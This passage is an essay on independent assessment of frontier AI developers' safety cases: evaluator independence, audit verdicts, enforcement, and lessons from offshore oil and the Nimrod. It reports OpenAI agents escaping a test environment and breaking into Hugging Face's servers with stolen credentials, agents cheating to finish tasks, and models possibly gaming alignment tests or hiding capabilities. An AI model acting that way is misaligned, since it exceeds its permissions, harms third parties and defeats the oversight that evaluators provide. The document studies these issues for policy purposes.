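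METR refuses payment but still doesn't have full control over its published wording. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's report on the model. METR's summaries for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) and Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) came out under the same terms. An edit can be harder for readers to allow for than a redaction, which usually leaves a visible gap. For example, "We found no evidence" and "we could not rule out" may both be true of the same test, and a reader can't tell which METR wrote first. Publishing the first draft next to the final version would solve this.

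Most of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 also came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff. METR added a few tests during ten working days of access. Relying on the company's evidence may be a sensible use of limited time, but it let Anthropic largely decide what evidence METR saw.

METR's past work shows how much an evaluator depends on the developer's permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, twelve of which METR produced in partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator can also test a closed model after its release without the developer's help, as METR occasionally does,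 but it cannot test the internal models that may be the most dangerous this way.

There are signs that dependence hasn't stopped METR from criticizing developers. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, and Anthropic continued to work with METR. In the early 2026 pilot, the companies also agreed that they could withhold their own confidential information from the public report but had no right to approve it. However, these companies volunteered, and the reviews found low risk. A developer with a dangerous model and a release date to meet would have a much stronger reason to look for a more lenient reviewer.

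Anthropic has also chosen the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, a hard case for its rule that evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate. In December 2025, the two firms announced a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic as a client, but its evaluators may have colleagues whose sales targets depend on Claude. An assessor in that position should at least disclose how much the whole firm earns from the developer's products.

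In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, hopes that AI evaluation will follow the example of larger, established industries. Apollo is right that those industries have more experience. But in many of them, including financial auditing, the client still hires and pays the auditor, so AI assessors should be selective about what they copy.

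### The review that Anthropic's trust did not request

Anthropic's managers can start an outside review of a risk report, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one. When the August 2026 report appeared, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not requested a review and wrote that, if he were the trust, he would request one next time. He thought well of the report overall, provided that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst of what it knew. An outside reviewer with access to the company's records could have checked whether it was.

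Mowshowitz was writing in August, and the reviews of two sections by Jurkovic and colleagues and by METR came in October and November, so they don't make him wrong. They also don't show that the trust changed its mind, because Anthropic describes METR's reviews of its reports as work that the company itself did with METR.

A request from the trust could have led to a review before publication, when the findings might still have changed the report. The trust could also have chosen the reviewer and settled any dispute over redactions, which would have taken both decisions away from the managers whose work was under review. The trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so it is less independent than a regulator, but giving it this role needs no new law.

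### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

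OpenAI says an investigation found a pattern of misconduct in which the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in, and has not disclosed the specific violations.

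The three deny this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter of October 8, they denied leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model, and said they had done nothing wrong in their dealings with METR. They fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access.

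Outsiders can't settle this dispute while the evidence stays private. A company may legitimately dismiss someone for passing secrets to an outsider without permission, even if the outsider is a trusted evaluator. But this dismissal can affect other staff regardless of who is right. An engineer who has seen METR's main contact lose his job, with no public explanation of what he did, may give the next assessor shorter answers. The assessor would find the interviews less useful without knowing why.

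To protect both sides, the developer and the assessor could agree in writing, before an assessment starts, what staff may share and through which channel. A contact could then show that a disclosure was allowed. The developer could also promise to tell the assessor promptly if it dismisses or reassigns a contact, and to let the assessor interview that person afterwards.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

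| Remedy | Best evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the assessor | False reports fell by about 80% in Gujarat, where this was part of the package | Its effect without the other parts |
| A central pool pays | The same package | Whether the source of the money mattered, or only the higher pay |
| A second team re-checks the work | The same package | Whether it helps with judgements that nobody can measure |
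| Rotation | Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | Whether reports would have been even worse without it |
| Liability or loss of licence | Gujarat's threat to strike off auditors did not prevent false reports either | Whether an enforced threat would work |

The first three have the best evidence, but only in combination, so a lawmaker who copied just one could not expect Gujarat's results. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Paying AI assessors well may therefore achieve little unless someone checks their work.

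Money should not be a serious obstacle. A standing team of 20 assessors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. If the six companies in the White House accord shared this equally, each would pay about $1.7 million, or a third of 1% of the revenue at which the Illinois law starts to apply. Finding the assessors is harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while perhaps a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer. A lottery among all of them might send a specialist in cyberattacks to judge a biology argument, so the body in charge would first have to select those with the right skills and then draw lots among them.

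Re-checks should be random and unannounced, as they were in Gujarat. A second team could rerun a fifth of an assessor's tests on a stored copy of the same model. For ratings that nobody can verify, a regulator could borrow the design of the laboratory studies by giving several teams the same evidence, telling half that the developer had hired them and half that the state had, and comparing their ratings. A consistent difference between the two groups would directly measure the bias.

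Rotating auditors looks like a weaker remedy. Short and colleagues found that auditors returning to a factory reported only slightly fewer violations than new ones, and if the developer chooses the new auditor, that auditor has the same reasons to please it as the old one had. After a wave of American accounting scandals, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that listed companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform law did not require it.

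How well liability deters lenient audits depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. The auditor with $2 million of future profit at stake might face $20 million in damages for wrongly approving a developer's controls. Leniency is profitable if the chance of discovery is 5%, because the expected damages are $1 million, but not if it is 20%, because they rise to $4 million. The break-even point is 10%. Lawmakers could also strengthen the deterrent by raising the damages, but no auditor could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, and many weak approvals would never lead to harm that a court could trace. Re-checks raise the chance of discovery without waiting for an accident, so liability would probably work better alongside them than in their place.

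## Giving a verdict and getting problems fixed

After an assessor tests the argument and the controls, an executive, regulator or customer has to decide what to do about the model, and may read only the last page of the assessment. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers largely control how others interpret evaluation results. A fixed form of verdict reduces that control, because a company cannot easily present an "adverse opinion" as good news.

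### Four possible verdicts

An assessor can accept a developer's justification, accept it with conditions, reject it, or decline to conclude because there is too little evidence. Financial auditors have similar options. They give a clean opinion if they have enough evidence that a company's accounts contain no material errors (those large enough to matter to readers). Otherwise, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish edition of an international standard, makes the opinion depend partly on whether the problem is "pervasive", meaning that it affects the accounts broadly or is fundamental to understanding them.

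| Reason for not giving a clean opinion | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects the accounts as a whole, and in a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion.

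If an AI developer's filter failed to cover one minor product for a week, a qualified opinion would probably be enough. But if the assessor shows that the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, this undermines every test of the model's behaviour, and a justification that rests on those tests deserves an adverse opinion. If the assessor hasn't shown this but lacks the evidence to rule it out, they should issue a disclaimer of opinion.

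A useful verdict often needs both a qualified opinion and conditions for acceptance. The qualification describes what was wrong during the period under review, and the conditions specify what the developer must do next and by when.

Disclaimers of opinion may be common in AI audits. The UK's AI Security Institute once judged the science too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gave the best one 34% and the median one 18%. They found that when commitments are vague, it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. Auditors must also disclaim an opinion when they have enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but cannot tell how these might combine. IAASA calls such cases extremely rare, but they may be less rare for a model whose tools, filters and users all keep changing.

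A developer that expects an adverse opinion might prefer a disclaimer, and could try to get one by withholding evidence. When a company's management restricts access to evidence, financial auditors first ask it to lift the restriction. If it refuses, they tell the board and look for another way to get the evidence. If there is none, and a pervasive problem could go undetected as a result, they resign or, if that is impractical, disclaim an opinion. The disclaimer must give the reason and describe any other faults they know of that would have changed their opinion. It must also state that the company engaged them to audit the accounts, not that they audited them.

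Under the same rule, an AI developer that obstructed its assessor could not honestly advertise an independent audit. An assessor's resignation has less effect if the public never hears of it, so the contract should let the assessor announce it. A board or regulator that puts the burden of proof on the developer should treat a disclaimer as a failure to meet that burden.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

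Readers also need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assessing things other than past accounts, distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, auditors do enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and they state the conclusion positively, as in "The filter met the developer's criteria." For limited assurance, they do less work, perhaps relying more on questions and testing fewer records, and they write something like "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the filter failed to meet the criteria."

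A limited-assurance conclusion sounds almost as strong as a reasonable-assurance one, but it would be true even if the auditor had hardly looked. The IAASB therefore requires limited-assurance reports to summarise the work done and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. These two levels are separate from the four AI Assurance Levels.

The standard also lets assessors reach separate conclusions about different parts of a subject, at different levels of assurance, which suits AI well. They could give reasonable assurance that a filter ran all year, limited assurance that the red team resembled real attackers, and no opinion on the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

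The developer may then quote only the most flattering part. IAASA reduces this danger in accounting by barring auditors who reject the accounts as a whole, or disclaim an opinion on them, from approving one part in the same report under the same accounting rules. An AI assessor who finds the controls inadequate could likewise refuse to call any single control adequate. The assessor could still report that the developer followed its framework, because that is a separate question with separate criteria.

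An auditor who judges only whether a developer's risk report is accurate could give a clean opinion on a bad filter, as long as the report admits that the filter misses, say, one dangerous request in five. When a company's own statement properly describes a material problem, the IAASB tells auditors to give a qualified or adverse conclusion about the subject itself, here the filter. If the terms of the audit specifically require a conclusion about the statement, auditors must at least draw readers' attention to the admitted problem.

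### Separating the conclusion from the argument

A verdict should state separately whether the developer's conclusion is right and whether the justification supports it. In May 2026, for example, METR agreed that a risk was very low but did not agree that Anthropic's report had shown this.

The two answers call for different actions. If the conclusion is right but the argument is weak, the developer can usually keep selling the model but should not reuse the argument for the next model. If the argument is reasonable on the evidence it cites but the assessor knows of a new attack that gets past the filter, the developer needs to repair the filter at once.

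An assessor who can give only one verdict will be tempted to pass a poor argument if the model seems safe. With separate verdicts on the argument and on the model's safety, the assessor can criticise the argument without implying that the model is dangerous.

### A model opinion

The following opinion is about an invented developer. It draws on the contents the IAASB requires and adds an expiry date and events that would end it early.

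> **Opinion on the pathogen controls of Larkmoor AI, December 1, 2026**  
> **Scope:** The assessors examined the filters and account bans meant to stop customers from using Larkmoor's model L4 to make a pathogen. The review covered June 1 to October 31, 2026, and excluded use inside the company and theft of the model.  
> **Criteria:** Larkmoor set two limits in March, before testing began. Its filters must miss fewer than 1% of dangerous requests, and no novice may get usable instructions within 100 hours of trying.  
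> **Evidence seen:** The assessors sent 300 dangerous requests of their own and paid ten novices to attack the controls for 100 hours each. They read the filter logs for four weeks of their choice and interviewed six employees. Larkmoor stated in writing that it had disclosed everything relevant.  
> **Findings:** The filters stopped all 300 requests, and no novice succeeded. However, the filters did not cover Larkmoor's bulk-processing service for nine days in October. Larkmoor kept no logs of that service, so nobody can tell what the model answered there.  
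> **Opinion on the limits:** Except for the bulk service on those nine days, the filters met the first limit (reasonable assurance). With the same exception, the assessors saw nothing to suggest that a novice could get usable instructions within 100 hours (limited assurance).  
> **Opinion on the argument:** Larkmoor concludes that the current risk from novices is low. Its argument does not show this, because it assumes without evidence that banned customers stay away. The assessors still think the conclusion is probably right, because Larkmoor caught 19 of the 20 banned testers they sent back under new names.  
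> **Residual risk:** People with specialist training could probably defeat the controls. Larkmoor's board accepted this risk on November 24.  
> **Condition:** Larkmoor must start logging the bulk service by December 15. The assessors will test the logs in January.  
> **Expiry:** This opinion lapses on March 31, 2027. It lapses sooner if Larkmoor replaces L4 or a filter, gives L4 new tools, loosens either limit or finds another gap longer than a day, or if anyone shows that a novice can get usable instructions. Larkmoor must tell the assessors about any such event within two days.

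The assessors give the second limit weaker assurance because its sample is small. By the arithmetic for clean samples, 300 blocked requests support a miss rate below 1%, but the failure of all ten novices is still consistent with a success rate of about 25% among novices.

The sentence about specialists is the most worrying. Larkmoor's limits do not mention specialists, so Larkmoor could meet both limits even if a trained biologist got past its controls. The assessors had to judge Larkmoor by its own criteria, but they reported the omission where a board member would see it. They should also ask Larkmoor to add a limit for specialists before the next assessment.

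### When an opinion should lapse

An assessor's opinion on an AI model has to state how long it remains valid, because customers use it to decide whether to rely on the model next month. An opinion on last year's accounts needs no expiry date, because the year is over. Financial auditors must respond if they learn of facts that might have changed their report, but the IAASB does not require them to keep checking.

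In its March and May 2026 reviews, METR promised to publish an updated review if Anthropic's revised public text contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions. The promise covers changes to the report but not to the model or its controls.

The expiry date guards against changes that nobody notices. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that such a change undermines the opinion. The chance that the opinion still holds is 81% after two months, 66% after four, 53% after six and only 28% after twelve, when an annual opinion would expire. The 10% is invented, but an assessor could estimate a real figure by counting how often past changes at the company would have altered a finding.

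A new review does not have to repeat everything. If Larkmoor replaces one filter, the assessors can send their dangerous requests again without repeating the interviews. If it replaces the model, they should repeat nearly all the tests, because the new model may be more capable in biology and its answers may get past the old filter in different ways.

The assessors should also keep each finding open until they have tested the fix. Larkmoor could promise logs by December 15 and start logging that day, but leave out half the requests. A public list could show which fixes the assessors have checked, which they have not, and which problems the company has decided not to fix.

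### Whether developers act on findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 18, 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluators' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

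The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard, as defined by the developers' own safety frameworks. Of those findings, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to credit the finding explicitly. The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

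The study counts only public, attributed responses, so it misses fixes that were private or uncredited. A company may have fixed a weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers to it, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the people who prompted it. If companies had fixed half of the 154 unanswered significant findings in these ways, the share without a response would fall from 86% to 43%. For the share to fall below 20%, they would have had to fix at least 119. Companies had also had only about three months to respond to some of the latest findings before the study came out.

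Other errors could make companies look better than they are. A company can announce a new safeguard that does not work, and the announcement alone would not reveal this. The researchers also had to judge whether a response was proportionate, and another team might judge this differently.

The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has acted, but much weaker evidence that companies usually do nothing. Evaluators could find out more by repeating their original tests on the models now in use. If an old attack still works, the company has not fixed the problem. If the attack now fails, the company may have fixed the problem on purpose or by accident, but customers are safer either way.

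### Follow-up in other industries

The Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. An evaluator with excellent access may still achieve little if nobody is required to respond to its findings.

American oversight bodies have several ways to get a response to their findings. The Food and Drug Administration normally asks a drug maker to reply to a warning letter within 15 working days, and it can inspect the factory again before it closes the case. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot order repairs, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board sends the department. The board then publishes its view of the replies. The Public Company Accounting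 Oversight Board keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them satisfactorily.

The PCAOB's approach would suit many AI findings, because a developer could repair a hole in a filter before attackers read about it. But twelve months is far too long for a company that may replace its model several times a year. An assessor could allow 30 days, then test the repair and publish the result. Publishing successful repairs too would have let the Belfer researchers count them.

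### Who can act on an adverse verdict

A developer's own board can act fastest. Before financial auditors issue a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, they must tell the board what led to it and how they propose to word it. An AI assessor who did the same would give the board a chance to stop a release, but would also give the company a chance to argue over the wording. The warning helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks published by five leading developers sometimes didn't make clear who had the authority to decide.

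In Illinois, where only the attorney general can enforce the audit law, an unfavourable report could help prove a violation. The grounds for penalties include failing to report critical incidents and making prohibited misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. If the auditor finds that a filter was off for a month and the developer had told the public it was always on, the attorney general could investigate that false statement. The developer must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, as Levi and colleagues note, so officials who obtained the reports could check whether the same fault recurred each year.

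Members of the public cannot sue under the Illinois law or New York's similar RAISE Act. California's law does not expressly bar such suits, according to Wilson Sonsini, and it lets covered employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. That could protect an engineer who reveals that managers ignored a dangerous finding, but it does not make the managers fix the problem.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets its AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, or to check compliance when the information it already has is insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall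 the model. If the developer offers during talks to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding.

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and carry fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, 3% is €600 million. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

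A private assessor's adverse opinion does not automatically trigger the European powers. The AI Office would have to notice it, judge that it raised a serious question and find people to investigate. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, writes Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, through which an adverse opinion could reach it. By October, incidents at AI labs had given the rules their first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

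An industry body might eventually act too. In September, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers and can fine or expel them. An AI body with similar powers could require a developer to fix a fault before release, but its members would first have to agree to give it those powers.

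Until then, large customers have some leverage. A bank or hospital's contract could let it stop using a model without penalty if the assessor's opinion lapses or the developer misses a deadline for fixing a problem.

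## Whether the arrangement suits dangerous capabilities

Even if an assessor does everything described so far, the arrangement itself may not suit AI. Other industries have relied on companies' own safety arguments for decades, with mixed results. British offshore oil platforms probably became safer after operators had to write safety cases. But the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, missed a fault that later killed everyone aboard one of the planes.

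### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

On July 6, 1988, a leak on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 men. Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and June 1988. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found a striking contrast between the inspectors' findings and the evidence he heard.

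Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Mansfield (1992) describes the change as a move from prescriptive to goal-setting rules, with operators responsible for showing that their measures were fit for purpose. The government also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Regulations followed in 1992, according to a later HSE review.

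The offshore rules go further than most AI laws in two ways. Cullen wanted HSE to approve each safety case, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, so an operator could not proceed just by publishing its argument. Under a 1996 amendment, an independent and competent person must also verify an installation's safety-critical parts, as HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* explains.

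Some of the benefits were easy to see. After the disaster, operators assessed whether they needed more seabed equipment to cut platforms off from the oil and gas in their pipelines. They installed 57 more of these systems for more than £250 million.

It is harder to tell how much safer the rules made platforms overall. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* concluded in 1995 that risk had fallen substantially, but that the industry's own initiatives had also contributed. It estimated that compliance cost £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. Baily's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996) reported that the risk to an individual worker had fallen by about 70%. Baily worked for HSE, and the figure came from the operators' own calculations, so neither source was neutral.

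Leaks are easier to measure than risk. According to Energy Voice, a study led by University of Aberdeen academics found that oil and gas leaks fell by an average of 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the age and type of installation. That is a fall of about 40% over the whole period. Acheampong and the other researchers noted that very little earlier analysis had tested the industry's belief in the rules.

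The study attributes this fall to the safety-case rules. However, operators finished implementing the rules in November 1995, so the study had almost no British platforms without safety cases for comparison. Better equipment or fresh memories of Piper Alpha might explain part of the fall.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot duct. The aircraft's manufacturers had created this danger through design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

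Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. His executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, describes how three organisations failed to produce one between 2001 and 2005.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The defence ministry's Nimrod team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later classed the fire risk as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

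These failures stemmed from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books, but the people writing it treated it as paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017) added in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write it. Officials accepted the safety case during a PowerPoint session.

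The Nimrod's 30 years of flying did not show that the aircraft was safe, and an AI developer that cites its models' clean record has far less experience to draw on.

Haddon-Cave also complained that audits of safety cases looked at process more than substance. He quoted a former railway inspector who had told an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash in London that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Illinois's audit clause mostly concerns compliance, so its audits may also neglect the check on adequacy that the public needs.

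Despite all this, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and wanted the military to keep using them. He recommended that the regulator or the armed forces, rather than the manufacturer, write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for British military aircraft, now teaches readers about the mistakes made with the Nimrod. Anthropic already calls its documents "risk reports", but a new name does little to reduce bias if the company selling the model still writes them.

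### Whether safety cases invite bias

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the problem lies partly in the format. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she notes that certifiers differ greatly in how they decide whether a system is safe and what evidence they require. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* lists this confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. According to a summary by the safety researcher Andrew Rae, she has also suggested that regulators who read such arguments adopt the writers' outlook when they should act as opponents.

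A related worry is that writing the justification displaces safety work. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend all their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, was unconvinced. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, it did not badly affect the private engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf. His example is weaker now, because Boeing's engineers did similar work on the 737 MAX. But the MAX also supports part of his argument, since it suggests that assessors can go wrong without a safety-case regime. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation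 Bias*, knew companies that had presented the same arguments for the same equipment with and without a safety-case regime, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated them.

These replies rely on personal experience, and biased assessors might not notice their own bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. If that is right, telling the writers to be objective won't help much, and a developer would do better to pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe.

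Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, also accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, even though they work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method. The main review of whether safety cases work relied on earlier literature and on interviews with people who use them.

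A controlled experiment would be expensive, because a company would have to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues add that a safety case always has some effect, if only by taking money from other safety work. It is therefore useful to compare a safety case with other ways to spend that money, including detailed standards for what engineers must do.

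AI researchers could run a small version of this experiment more cheaply, because they can copy a model exactly. They could plant the same dangerous faults in several copies, then have some teams write and review a safety case while others work through a fixed checklist. Counting the faults each group found would give better evidence than anyone has now, though it would not settle how well either method works at a real company.

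### Five conditions for using the method on AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues that safety cases could be as useful for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power, but that more has to happen before they can substantially inform decisions. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) is more cautious. It points out that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that AI assurance lacks theories that would let engineers vouch for a model's behaviour.

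A safety case is easier to trust under five conditions, which an offshore platform meets at least roughly. AI meets them less well, and its shortfalls differ depending on whether the risk comes from people misusing a model or from a model with aims of its own.

| Condition | Offshore platform | Catastrophic misuse | Misaligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know the main hazards | Yes | Mostly, for known weapons | Only in outline |
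| Failures produce data | Yes, from small leaks | Very little | Some, from minor incidents |
| The system changes slowly | Yes | No | No |
| A competent regulator can say no | Yes | Only in part | Hardly |
| The system does not react to tests | Yes | Attackers do, and the model might | No |

**Known hazards.** Engineers have long known that gas can escape on an offshore platform and burn. Biologists can list the steps needed to make a known pathogen, and a developer can test whether its model helps with each. Nobody can write such a list for a kind of weapon that does not exist yet. According to Cotra, researchers have yet to agree on how to measure whether more capable AI would work against the people meant to control it. She thinks it is hard to limit the risk estimate confidently even a few months ahead, because self-improving AI might suddenly become much more capable.

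Most leaks on an offshore platform do no harm, but engineers can learn from them where a fire could start. In contrast, people who try to misuse an AI system rarely report their failed attempts, so developers learn about misuse mainly from their own logs and tests.

There is more data on misbehaving AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) covered patterns across the industry and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, where Painter is president, has also collected incidents from public reports, companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much the agent tried to conceal.

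These incidents may be less informative than small leaks. Small and large leaks can both start with the same corroded pipe, so counting the small ones helps engineers predict the large ones. In most of METR's evidence, agents cheated or overstepped to finish a task, or to appear to have finished it. Nobody knows whether a model that cheats on a programming task is also more likely to try to seize power.

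**A system that changes slowly.** The Nimrod's dangerous design changes were about ten years apart, and its safety case still missed their combined effect. AI developers change their models several times a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Rapid change is worst for inability claims, because developers are working to add many of the abilities they claim are absent, as Barrett and colleagues pointed out about Google DeepMind's safety case. Some controls last longer. For example, vetting customers can still keep out a terrorist after the model becomes better at biology.

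Developers can also slow down, which would give assessors more time. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, after a wave of incidents in 2026. But the companies chose to do this themselves and could reverse it.

The arrangement needs a competent regulator. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on the regulatory culture among the main criticisms of assurance cases. Inspectors had access to the Piper Alpha oil platform and still missed its faults, so a regulator needs skill as well as access. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but it has few people to evaluate models. Governments can borrow weapons experts to judge an argument about misuse, but experts on misaligned models are scarcer,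 and many work for the developers.

The arrangement suits systems that do not react to tests. A pipe, for example, behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. Attackers change their methods when they meet a new filter, though a red team can imitate this to some extent. An argument about misuse also assumes that the model did its best on tests of dangerous knowledge. Doubts about the model's alignment therefore weaken that argument too, because a misaligned model might have hidden what it knew.

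This condition fails for misaligned models, where an assessor most needs it to hold. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game their developers' alignment tests. In early 2026, METR gave little weight to such tests or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. It relied partly on the fact that the developers' most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which let monitors read the reasoning. A safety case that relies on this limit should lapse if a new design removes it.

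On this evidence, a developer's argument can reasonably support decisions about known kinds of misuse, provided that someone competent can reject it. For risks from misaligned models, the argument helps other people find the weak points, but it should not by itself entitle the developer to go ahead.

### METR's own case across four companies

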